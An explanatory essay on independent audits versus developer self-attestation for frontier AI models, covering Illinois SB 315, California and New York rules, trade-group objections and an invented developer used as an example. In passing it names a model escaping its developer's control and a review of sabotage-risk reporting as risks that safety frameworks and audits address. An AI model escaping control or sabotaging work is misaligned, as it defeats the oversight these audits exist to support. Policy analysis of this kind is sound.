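# Third-party audits and self-attestation for AI models: whether independent audits can be required now, and what happens when audit rules conflict

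## What an AI audit is and how it differs from self-attestation

In a third-party (or independent) audit, an outside body uses non-public information to examine whether an AI developer's claims or conduct meet stated criteria. Self-attestation is a developer's formal statement that it meets a requirement, which no outsider checks before it is accepted. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are choosing between the two, or combining them, for the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models.

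Lawmakers mostly want to check whether a company keeps the promises in its frontier AI framework. This is a published document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, reported that twelve companies had such a document in May 2025. The difficulty, they wrote, is that the people who carry out the framework know whether the company follows it, while customers, governments and sometimes the company's own board do not.

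Some lawmakers and researchers would require independent audits now. Others say no auditing profession exists yet and would rely on self-attestation and documented evidence in the meantime. A third group would license auditors first. These groups often misunderstand each other because they use terms loosely. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complained that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and "assurance" interchangeably, though these can have quite different goals.

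### The parts of an audit

An audit needs a claim, criteria, evidence, an examiner, and a reader who relies on the result. For example, an invented company called Fennick builds large language models, and its claim is the promise in its framework to test every model for bioweapons assistance before release.

The audit criteria are the rules or standards against which the auditor judges what it finds. Fennick's promise leaves open whether an old model retrained for one pharmaceutical customer is a new "model", whether a preview for business partners counts as "release", and whether an afternoon of questions from one biologist is a "test". Someone has to settle these questions before an auditor can reach a finding. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do it: apply the framework's words as they stand, translate them into a list of specific controls and check each one, or translate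 them into processes and grade how mature each process is. The auditor must also meet criteria for competence and independence. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, sets this requirement beside the criteria for the audit itself.

The evidence would be Fennick's list of releases, its test logs, and the messages in which managers approved each launch. The reader might be a regulator, an insurer or a hospital that wants to use the model. Readers usually cannot see the evidence, so they depend on the examiner's conclusion, and they often misunderstand how much it covers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, borrow the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public believes an audit guarantees, such as the absence of fraud, and the narrower job the auditor actually had.

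The value of the result also depends on who the examiner is. In a first-party check, Fennick's staff do the examining. In a second-party check, the examiner has a direct stake in the company's product, typically as a customer inspecting a supplier under a contract. In a third-party check, the examiner is an outsider with no such stake. Fennick's staff have the best access but the least credibility, while outsiders tend to have the most credibility but the least access, which is why Brundage and colleagues include non-public access in their definition of an audit.

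However, "third-party" assessors vary in how independent they are. Bogen grades independence by who controls the choice of systems, the questions and the publication of findings, and an outside firm can have little say over any of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, lists "supplementation" among the uses of outside assessors, in which a developer brings in specialists to design a test it lacks the expertise or staff to design itself. If Fennick hires a biology laboratory to write its bioweapons questions, the laboratory is helping Fennick with its own testing. That help may be very useful, but it is not an independent check of Fennick's claim.

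### Three activities that people call an audit

A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Suppose an outside laboratory gets access to Fennick's newest model and asks it 300 questions about growing and handling dangerous pathogens, once with Fennick's safety filters on and once with them off, and biologists grade the answers. The laboratory then knows how much help this version gave on these questions under these settings.

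The test's questions may still not measure the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar example, in which a test of pathogen knowledge may measure the ability to create a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The laboratory also hasn't learned whether Fennick ran its own test, whether it tested its other models, or whether a bad score would have delayed the launch. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company from one component. A correct evaluation of the flagship model doesn't rule out a riskier model elsewhere in the company, and it can go out of date within days if an engineer loosens a filter.

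In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer followed a law or its own published framework. Fennick's auditor would start with a list of the eleven models Fennick released that year and look for a dated test record for each. Ten releases comply, but the eleventh, the version for the pharmaceutical customer, went out nine days before anyone tested it. The auditor reports the deviation and Fennick's explanation for it.

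The laboratory could not find this. But the auditor has not established that the tests were any good. Fennick would have passed if it had promised an easy multiple-choice quiz and run it on time for all eleven models. The result also depends on the list of models being complete. If Fennick left off a twelfth model, the auditor could not tell from the records of the other eleven. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem and treat it as the core difficulty for audits that aim at high confidence.

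In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to keep risk acceptable, as well as whether the company followed them. Fennick's assessor would ask whether the test covers the steps where attackers get stuck, whether the score at which Fennick withholds a model is sensible, and whether the safeguards still work when someone tries to get around them. The assessor could well conclude that Fennick should have kept its promise all eleven times, and that the promise was too weak anyway because the test covers textbook knowledge and an attacker's main difficulty is laboratory work.

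Such a conclusion depends on what counts as "acceptable", which is partly a question of values. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that separates compliance audits from adequacy assessments, defines it as mitigation sufficient for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor probably couldn't judge that with a checklist. One commenter quoted by NTIA thought that auditors who face liability for false assurance should keep as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Much of a compliance audit can take that form once somebody has settled the definitions, but most of an adequacy assessment can't. A favourable assessment would show that a competent outsider had seen the evidence and thought the remaining risk acceptable, but not that no one will ever get dangerous help from a Fennick model.

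People disagree about whether one body should do all of this. Buck of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates generating facts from analysing evidence and finds it "pretty weird" that widely cited papers, including the one by Brundage and colleagues, treat them as one task. On this view, the skills differ, and most of the facts that matter will come from the company anyway, so the person weighing the whole case is several steps removed from the person running any one test. The argument about skills seems right, but an analyst who takes every fact from Fennick inherits Fennick's mistakes and omissions. Brundage and colleagues partly address this at their second level of assurance, where the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests to confirm that the company ran them as described.

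The labels in bills and papers don't reliably show which activity the writer means. Homewood and colleagues call a voluntary check a "compliance review" and keep "audit" for more formal examinations, which the law often requires. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil-liberties organisation, uses "third-party assessment" for all of these checks.

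### From a signed statement to a full audit

"Attestation" has two meanings. To an accountant, it is a report by an outside professional who has examined someone else's claim. In AI policy, it usually means the developer's own statement. Brundage and colleagues use it this way when they list "attestations about training processes" among the things a company gives its auditor. An accountant and a legislative aide could therefore both support "attestation" when one wants an outside examination and the other wants a statement from the developer. "Self-attestation" is clearer because it specifies that the developer is making the statement.

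A self-attestation can have legal force. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The threat of a penalty deters some false statements even when nobody checks them in advance, but far fewer if nobody could ever prove them false.

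The evidence file serves that purpose. It contains the test results, logs, decisions and records that a developer keeps to support its statements and can be required to show. For each model, Fennick's file would identify the exact version tested and include the questions, raw answers, grading rules, date, and name of whoever approved the release after seeing the score. It should also include failed and abandoned runs, because Fennick could otherwise repeat a test until the model passed and keep only that result. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without both records made at the time and truly independent verification. A log that Fennick's computers wrote on the day of the test is better evidence of what happened than a memo its lawyers wrote after an accident, because the memo would mostly show how the lawyers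 chose to describe the test.

Several arrangements fall between a bare statement and a full audit, and much of the policy debate is about which of them would be enough.

| Arrangement | What happens | What it would settle about Fennick's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | An executive signs that Fennick tested every model before release | Who is answerable if the statement is false |
| Statement backed by retained records | Fennick also keeps an evidence file, which no outsider has opened | That a later investigator should have something to examine |
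| Records open to a regulator | Officials can demand the file | Whether records exist for the models officials ask about, if they ask |
| Outside review of documents | An independent reviewer reads the file | Whether the records cover the listed models and agree with one another |
| Outside examination with access to staff and systems | An independent examiner also interviews employees, inspects release systems and reruns tests | Whether practice matches the paper, within the limits of the examiner's access and time |

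The first two arrangements are self-attestation, and so is the third if people may rely on the statement before an official has reviewed it. An outside check comes before reliance only in the last two, which differ more than the term "independent review" might suggest. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents describe a system's intended design and give limited insight into how it performs in operation. A reviewer with only Fennick's file would see a form recording that testing preceded release. An examiner with access to the release system could compare the two timestamps and ask the engineer who released the model what usually happens when the test runs late. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview protocol for this kind of work, with questions for each person involved about whether they carried out their responsibilities.

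Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence in a similar way, from organisation charts and board minutes, through process documents, to staff interviews and direct technical access. They put signed management statements in the least revealing group. Auditors still routinely collect these statements, so a full audit of Fennick would include a self-attestation as one piece of evidence among many.

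Homewood and colleagues warn that giving auditors more access could leak secrets and lead employees to censor themselves or move awkward conversations to channels that leave no trace. NTIA also worries that pressure to open internal assessments to outsiders may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. If Fennick's biologists expect a regulator to read their notes, they may write fewer. This seems to me a reason to specify in advance which records the company must keep, rather than to keep its records closed to outsiders.

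Even full audits differ in how much confidence they can give, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade audits of frontier developers. At AAL-1, the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, with limited non-public information. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and the top two levels not yet feasible, and they caution that audits at the lower levels are better at finding honest errors than fraud. For example, an AAL-1 audit might catch Fennick's late test but would probably miss a model that Fennick had set out to hide.

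### The law in December 2026

California and New York require large developers to publish frameworks but do not require an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The FRONTIER Act is pending in Congress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. The European Union's AI Act combines self-assessment by developers with assessment by outside bodies.

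## The case for requiring independent audits now

People who want mandatory audits point out that readers of a published framework have to take the company's word for most of it. Brundage and colleagues have written the fullest version of this argument, but they are more cautious than some legislators about concluding that because audits are valuable, the law should require them.

### Why publication and self-checking fall short

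Some safety information should stay secret. A detailed explanation of how to use a model to make a biological weapon would help an attacker, so companies already withhold such details. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important over time. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems inside the company, where outsiders cannot test them, and a system made of several interacting models will be hard to judge from its final answers. A stricter disclosure law wouldn't help much when the secrecy is legitimate. Someone trustworthy has to examine the information in private and report a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts.

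That argument works even if every company is completely honest, but advocates also doubt that companies judge themselves fairly. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for a business that wants to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a case where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns. They also note that outside oversight has often arrived only after people had died. The United States, for instance, made pre-market approval of drugs mandatory after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the Illinois audit law, likewise said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

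This history is better evidence against trusting companies than for trusting auditors. The drug disaster led to government approval, not private audits, and Enron and Wirecard both had auditors when their accounting frauds came to light. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, finds some reassurance in the Enron case in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, because the auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed as a result. But the threat of collapse works best on a firm with a valuable name and many other clients, and a new AI auditor may have neither. Brundage and colleagues give more direct evidence that outsiders find problems. They report that British and American government institutes tested models before release and identified safety issues, which the developers then fixed. Those were voluntary model evaluations, though, so a compliance auditor might not have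 found the same problems.

The most direct argument for making audits compulsory concerns competition. Suppose Fennick, the invented developer from the previous section, pays for a thorough audit and publishes the failures its auditor found. A rival can make the same safety claims without paying for an audit, and it has no failures to explain. Brundage and colleagues call this adverse selection. They hope that customers and insurers will come to prefer audited models, but concede that some developers have little interest in business customers or even in releasing products, so market pressure may never affect them. Requiring every developer to be audited and to publish the failures found would reduce Fennick's disadvantage, since its rival would have to publish failures too.

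Even so, Brundage and colleagues' formal recommendation is that governments demand audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. They describe a general mandate as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, and acknowledge that it could burden innovators without enough benefit. They also warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages corner-cutting.

Supporters of immediate legislation answer that the requirements are small compared with the danger. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* quotes Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who observed that even the developers seem unable to reliably predict or control their systems. Iwry regards testing and auditing as a foundation for further accountability. This argument is persuasive if a basic audit is feasible, and the Illinois law requires a fairly basic one.

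### What Illinois requires

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and that had more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A company with $400 million in revenue therefore owes no audit, however large its model. This weakens the objection from Jeremy Kudon, who directs a coalition of startups and told Schweikert that audits would be an "expensive requirement" for small companies with few lawyers. His point about the future is stronger, because the threshold stays at $500 million while the industry grows. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that only a handful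 of models exceed the computing threshold now, but that analysts project about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Lawyers disagree about what the auditor has to examine. The Act, as the Illinois General Assembly enacted it, requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, and several of the Act's duties are in other sections. Skadden, Cooley (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Crowell & Moring write that auditors will be "examining model risks and mitigations", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes a check against the developer's own framework.

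| Duty | Section | Starts | Inside the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | 10(a) | January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | 10(c) | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use of models | 10(e) | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 10(f) | January 1, 2027 | Yes |
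| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours | 15 | January 1, 2027 | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay fees | 18 | January 1, 2027 | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | 20 | January 1, 2027 | No |

An auditor therefore doesn't have to check whether Fennick reported an incident on time, although the framework must cover how Fennick identifies and responds to incidents. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test any models. The framework must address ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, mitigations and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but the developer chooses its own thresholds. So the audit assesses compliance rather than whether the framework is adequate.

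The ban on false statements may require the auditor to check a little more. If Fennick announces that its model gives no meaningful help with dangerous pathogens, an auditor checking Section 10(f) must consider whether that is true. The ban exempts reasonable, good-faith statements, so a cautious auditor might check only whether Fennick had decent grounds for the claim, though that would still be more than checking the date on a test record.

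Under the enacted text, the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and only the framework and audit requirements start in 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer later has 90 days before its audit duty begins. Cooley instead gives January 1, 2028 for the whole law, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts transparency reporting in 2028 along with audits.

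From that date, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The framework duty starts on the same day, so an auditor who began work then would have no record of compliance to examine. The first informative reports will probably appear in late 2028 or 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act doesn't require a licence or name a body that decides who is competent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it may not make the payment depend on the findings.

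The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. The access clause doesn't mention interviews or direct use of the developer's systems. The auditor must also assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, and that seems very hard to do from documents alone. An auditor could reasonably argue that this duty implies a right to interviews, though a developer might resist.

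The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with Section 10, describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and disclose the audit's methods, its staff and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

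The redactions are a weakness. The developer makes them, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and officials receive the same redacted report as everyone else. The audit clause still allows the redactions if officials ask for access. The main reason to have an auditor is that a trusted outsider can see what the public can't, but the company has considerable say over which of the auditor's findings anyone else reads. It must describe and justify each redaction, and keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so later investigators could request it.

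Only the attorney general can sue. A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report, or breaks its own framework faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the fines alone probably won't change much. But Cooley warns clients that an audit report could show regulators where to look and become evidence in litigation. Developers may worry more about that than about the fines.

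### How the audit clause survived in Illinois

Legislators had tried to require audits before. California's SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the clause before passing the bill. New York's RAISE Act also once had an audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, it was quietly dropped after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Both states kept a much weaker requirement. As Latham & Watkins explains, developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which amounts to a statement of their own policy.

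Illinois moved quickly by comparison. According to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *IL SB0315*, the bill had sat in the Senate since January 2025 under the placeholder title "BUSINESS-TECH" when Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Before the amendments, Representative Daniel Didech, who became the House sponsor of SB 315, had already listed third-party audits in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

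Schweikert reports that the clause drew an objection in committee from John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, who saw nothing in the draft to stop "my next-door neighbor" from being the auditor. The sponsors then clarified who could audit and what the report should contain, added protections for confidential information, and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Their amendments drew on requests from the state emergency agency, a nonprofit called Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. A trade group still objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards, but Curran signed on as a co-sponsor.

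Those concessions probably explain part of the result. The audit was also narrow enough that nobody had to agree on what counts as safe. And most of the bill's other duties already applied to the same companies in California or New York, so the audit was the main new burden.

Support from two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, must have helped as well. Both testified for the bill, and OpenAI told legislators it wanted a national standard focused on the most capable models and the worst harms. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the bill on July 6, presented it as a substitute for federal action. The Daily Herald quotes him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling.

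Critics have reason to examine the companies' motives. OpenAI had recently supported a bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a website that summarises AI news, OpenAI spokesperson Chris Lehane later called that blanket support an oversight and said the shield never reflected the company's position. The site concluded that OpenAI now preferred shaping state laws to fighting regulation altogether. Crowell & Moring note that on the day the House voted, OpenAI released a governance framework designed to match the rules in all three states. A company that has already done this work benefits if other states copy those rules.

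SB 315's audit requirement exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so it is a poor fit for the common suspicion that large companies welcome regulation because small rivals can't afford it. More plausibly, the large companies accepted a modest law in the hope of avoiding a demanding one. Iwry raised a version of this worry with Schweikert, asking whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or lock in low standards for the long term. Anthropic's part in the amendments is consistent with either outcome. Self-interested support for an audit clause doesn't make the audits less useful, but it is a good reason to read the access and redaction clauses carefully.

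The wording had spread to another state before Pritzker signed the bill. In a letter dated July 1, 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) opposed Section 106 of a Massachusetts bill, H 5227. According to the letter, the section would require annual audits of large frontier developers, with the same test of auditor competence as in Illinois. But the Massachusetts duty would begin on January 1, 2027, in a start year that Illinois had abandoned. Developers would have at most six months from the date of the letter to find an auditor. The trade group's complaint that no credible auditing system exists is much stronger against that timetable than against the Illinois one.

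### Whether a mandate creates its own auditors

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights predicts that the Illinois law will be a "much-needed catalyst" for auditing expertise, standards and methods, and that a 2028 start leaves enough time. The center offers no figures to support this, but accounting firms would have more reason to hire biosecurity specialists once several rich companies had to buy an audit every year from a known date. They have little reason to do so while audits are voluntary.

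Experience elsewhere supports part of this. Advocates' favorite analogy is financial auditing, and federal securities laws in the 1930s greatly increased demand for it. But New York had begun licensing public accountants in 1896, so the profession already existed. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which Cooley also mentions as a parallel, is a closer match. It required very large online platforms to undergo a new kind of independent audit, and the first reports, mostly from large accounting and consulting firms, appeared in late 2024, little more than a year after the duties began. Firms will probably offer to do the Illinois audits too, but it is much less certain that they will be competent.

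Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to be qualified at first. Traditional auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm advises developers to start looking now and to consider auditors from related fields such as cybersecurity. Since only a few companies are likely to meet both thresholds in 2028, a handful of good teams might be enough, which makes the deadline less daunting. But audit firms may not want to train many specialists for so few customers, and an auditor with only two clients would depend heavily on each.

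Before then, people with different skills need to form teams, and those teams need practice. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia of large firms and specialist organisations, with academics doing some of the technical work. Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, which would train both the auditor and the company. Auditors have a little experience to build on. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels.

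Somebody also has to define "generally accepted auditing standards" for frontier developers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights proposes that the Illinois emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. The center also wants developers to write commitments that an auditor can check. As an example of one that an auditor can't check, it cites a framework that says the company "may also solicit external expert input". The company can't break that commitment, so an auditor would learn nothing by testing it.

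Liability could be another obstacle. An auditor usually has far less money than the developer it examines, and a critical report might provoke a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors would sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable. They recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

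The Illinois law creates demand for audits, sets the date and gives everyone about eighteen months from signing to prepare. Because each published report must describe its methods, later auditors can copy what worked and critics can compare firms' approaches, as long as the redactions leave enough detail. The emergency management agency must also report every year from January 2029, and it can recommend changes to the Act.

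The Illinois Act provides no money for training auditors, creates no body to write their standards or inspect their work, and offers no special protection from lawsuits. It also doesn't direct the agency to issue guidance on audits. California may fill some of these gaps, since the Transparency Coalition reports that legislators there have created a register of AI auditors and a process for setting standards.

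The Act also has no waiver for a developer that can't find a qualified auditor. If good auditors are scarce in 2028, a developer will probably hire the best firm available and hope that it counts as competent. The attorney general could challenge that choice, because the penalty applies to a developer that fails to obtain an audit "as required", and the auditor's competence is one of the requirements. A court might then have to define "competent AI auditor" before any professional body has.

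## The case for self-attestation and documented evidence first

Opponents of the Illinois law argue that the state should not require audits yet because there is no agreed definition of a competent auditor. Three American technology trade associations wrote to Illinois officials against the audit clause between May 22 and June 5, 2026, and all three made nearly the same complaint. They said that there is no agreed way to audit a frontier developer and that no authority certifies auditors or disciplines those who do poor work, yet the state can fine a company that fails to get a proper audit.

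Financial auditing has all of these things. *Enhancing AI Accountability*, published in October 2024 by the business-software trade group BSA, compares it with AI auditing in detail. Auditors of listed American companies must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes standards for their work, inspects their firms and disciplines those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the board. For AI, BSA found only pieces of such a system, such as a body that accredits firms to certify companies against a few international standards.

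Suppose two firms bid to audit Fennick, the invented developer. One would read three of its eleven test records. The other would read all eleven, interview the engineers and charge five times as much. Both say they follow best practice, and Fennick has no rulebook for judging whether the attorney general would accept the cheaper audit. Bos (2026) made this point to Governor JB Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice, an internet trade association, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*: "Companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist."

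Bos goes too far in adding that the law has no standards for what audits should assess. Many of the criteria are the developer's own promises, which Fennick can word clearly enough to check. Illinois hasn't set rules for the auditor's own work, such as how many records to examine, but that is a smaller gap.

In testimony to a House committee on May 26, Bos also objected to a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk", asking whether a 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent chance would be reasonable. An auditor would struggle to decide that. But the duties that auditors check under the enacted Act include no such ban, and Bos left the point out of the veto request a week later.

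### What each trade group wants

In a letter to the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2026) urged Illinois lawmakers to wait until California and New York had put their AI laws into effect, and then evaluate the results. It noted that Colorado had recently revised its AI law after trouble implementing it. The wait would be fairly long, since New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and the first annual report from the office that runs it is due in 2028. Illinois might also learn little about audits by waiting, because neither state requires them. Published frameworks could show whether developers disclose enough, but not whether an outside firm can check what they disclose.

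In June, NetChoice's Bos asked Pritzker to veto the bill or, failing that, to strike the audit clause through an amendatory veto, which lets an Illinois governor return a bill with specific changes. Either outcome would have left Illinois with no date for audits. The May testimony had offered another option, an independent study of whether the auditors and standards existed or realistically could, with audits taking effect only once both were in place. The June request doesn't mention a study.

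CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) also sought a veto, but argued that Illinois should at least study feasibility before requiring audits. Illinois would determine whether qualified and credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to ensure consistency and accountability, and whether the state needs to license or certify them. This request is the easiest to turn into policy because it specifies what Illinois would have to know before a mandate made sense. CCIA proposed no deadline for answering these questions, though the two state laws it cited as models have deadlines.

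BSA, writing about AI in general a year and a half before the Illinois vote, favours impact assessments over audits for high-risk systems. Ng (2024), in *BSA Calls for Congress To Follow Globally Interoperable Standards When Developing Legislation*, quotes BSA's Aaron Cooper: "Until there's a standard to audit against, an audit wouldn't have any meaning." An impact assessment is an internal document in which a company records, for example, how representative its training data are, why it chose its tests and what could go wrong. Regulators could request it during an investigation. BSA argues that a company's own staff may understand its product best, that the company's secrets stay in-house, and that small firms can do the assessments with their existing staff.

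BSA accepts voluntary audits but would postpone any mandate until consensus-based international standards exist. Large technology companies help write such standards, so this condition would give them some influence over when a mandate could begin.

### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument predates the frontier AI laws. NTIA gathered public comments for its March 2024 report on AI accountability, and the report's chapter *Required Evaluations* lists opponents of mandatory audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, thought requiring them was premature. HRPA, an employers' group commenting on AI in employment, wrote that there were no mature standards for measuring bias. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to let industry assess itself, and the Developers Alliance wanted accountability measures to stay voluntary. The US Chamber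 of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

Many of these commenters were thinking of ordinary business uses of AI, where a small firm might have to buy an audit. Their point about standards applies fairly well to frontier developers, but their point about cost doesn't, because of the Illinois law's revenue threshold.

The 2026 letters from CTA, NetChoice and CCIA oppose an audit mandate but don't propose a signed self-attestation or an evidence file in its place. Apart from BSA's, the clearest proposals for documented evidence came from two companies that commented to NTIA. IBM said that organisations using AI for high-risk purposes should document their assessments in detail, keep them for a minimum period and make them auditable, so that an outsider could check them later even if nobody checks them now. According to NTIA's *Facilitate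 Internal and Independent Evaluations*, the accounting firm PwC recommended that companies either disclose assurance from a third party or explain that they have done no accountability work. PwC's rule would allow a company to do no such work as long as it said so publicly.

### One claim under an interim scheme

None of these proposals is a full interim scheme. A serious one would need a statement signed by a named officer, claims specific enough to be proved false, a file of evidence kept on record, access for a regulator on request, penalties for false statements, and a date on which the scheme ends or lawmakers review it.

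Fennick's promise to test every model for bioweapons assistance before release is too vague to sign as written. In a usable statement, Fennick would say that it made eleven models available to people outside the company in 2027, counting previews and versions for a single customer, and attach a list. For ten of them, it would say that it ran the fourth edition of its biological test on the exact version released, before any outsider had access. It would also disclose that it tested the eleventh, the version for the pharmaceutical customer, nine days late.

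Before signing this statement, the chief executive must make reasonable inquiries, such as getting written confirmation from the manager who approved each release. Without that rule, an executive would be safest knowing as little as possible.

For each model, the evidence file holds the test log, the release record and two digital fingerprints, one from the day of the test and one from the day of release. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. If the two fingerprints match, Fennick released the same model it tested.

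Suppose that officials pick four of the eleven files at random, and in one of them the fingerprints differ. An engineer retrained the model between the test and the launch, and nobody ran the test again, so Fennick's statement was false. The officials would ask whether the chief executive had reasonable grounds for it. If the manager had wrongly confirmed that everything was in order, Fennick might only have to correct the statement and run the test again, but if the manager had warned the chief executive, a heavy penalty would be appropriate.

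The size of the penalty matters because spot checks can miss bad records. If one of eleven files is bad and officials open four, they have a 36 percent chance of opening the bad one. With a maximum fine of $1 million, Fennick's expected fine for that record would be at most about $360,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $12 million every nine days, so it could easily gain more than the expected fine by launching before the test is done. To deter this, officials would have to open most of the files, or lawmakers would have to set penalties well above those in current state laws.

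Officials could check whether a twelfth model is missing from the list by comparing the list with Fennick's contracts and billing records. They wouldn't need to know biology to do that, but they would to judge the test itself. An interim scheme therefore shifts part of the shortage of experts from audit firms to the government, which has to either hire people who can understand the files or leave them unreviewed.

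If the self-attestation scheme simply expires on its end date, developers will owe no statement, and companies that dislike audits will benefit from waiting. Lawmakers could instead have independent audits begin on that date unless they vote to postpone them. Companies would then have a good reason to help write the standards.

### Statements that the law already requires

California and New York already require some of this. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the 2025 law known as SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework on ten topics and comply with it. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's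 emergency office a summary of any assessment of risk from its internal use of its models. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless a statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment's text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of California's wording but is somewhat stricter. The framework must describe each topic "in detail", and a developer needs the state's agreement to change the reporting schedule. The developer must also file a disclosure statement about its ownership and renew it at least every two years. Large developers share the cost of the state office that administers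 the Act, which partly solves the staffing problem.

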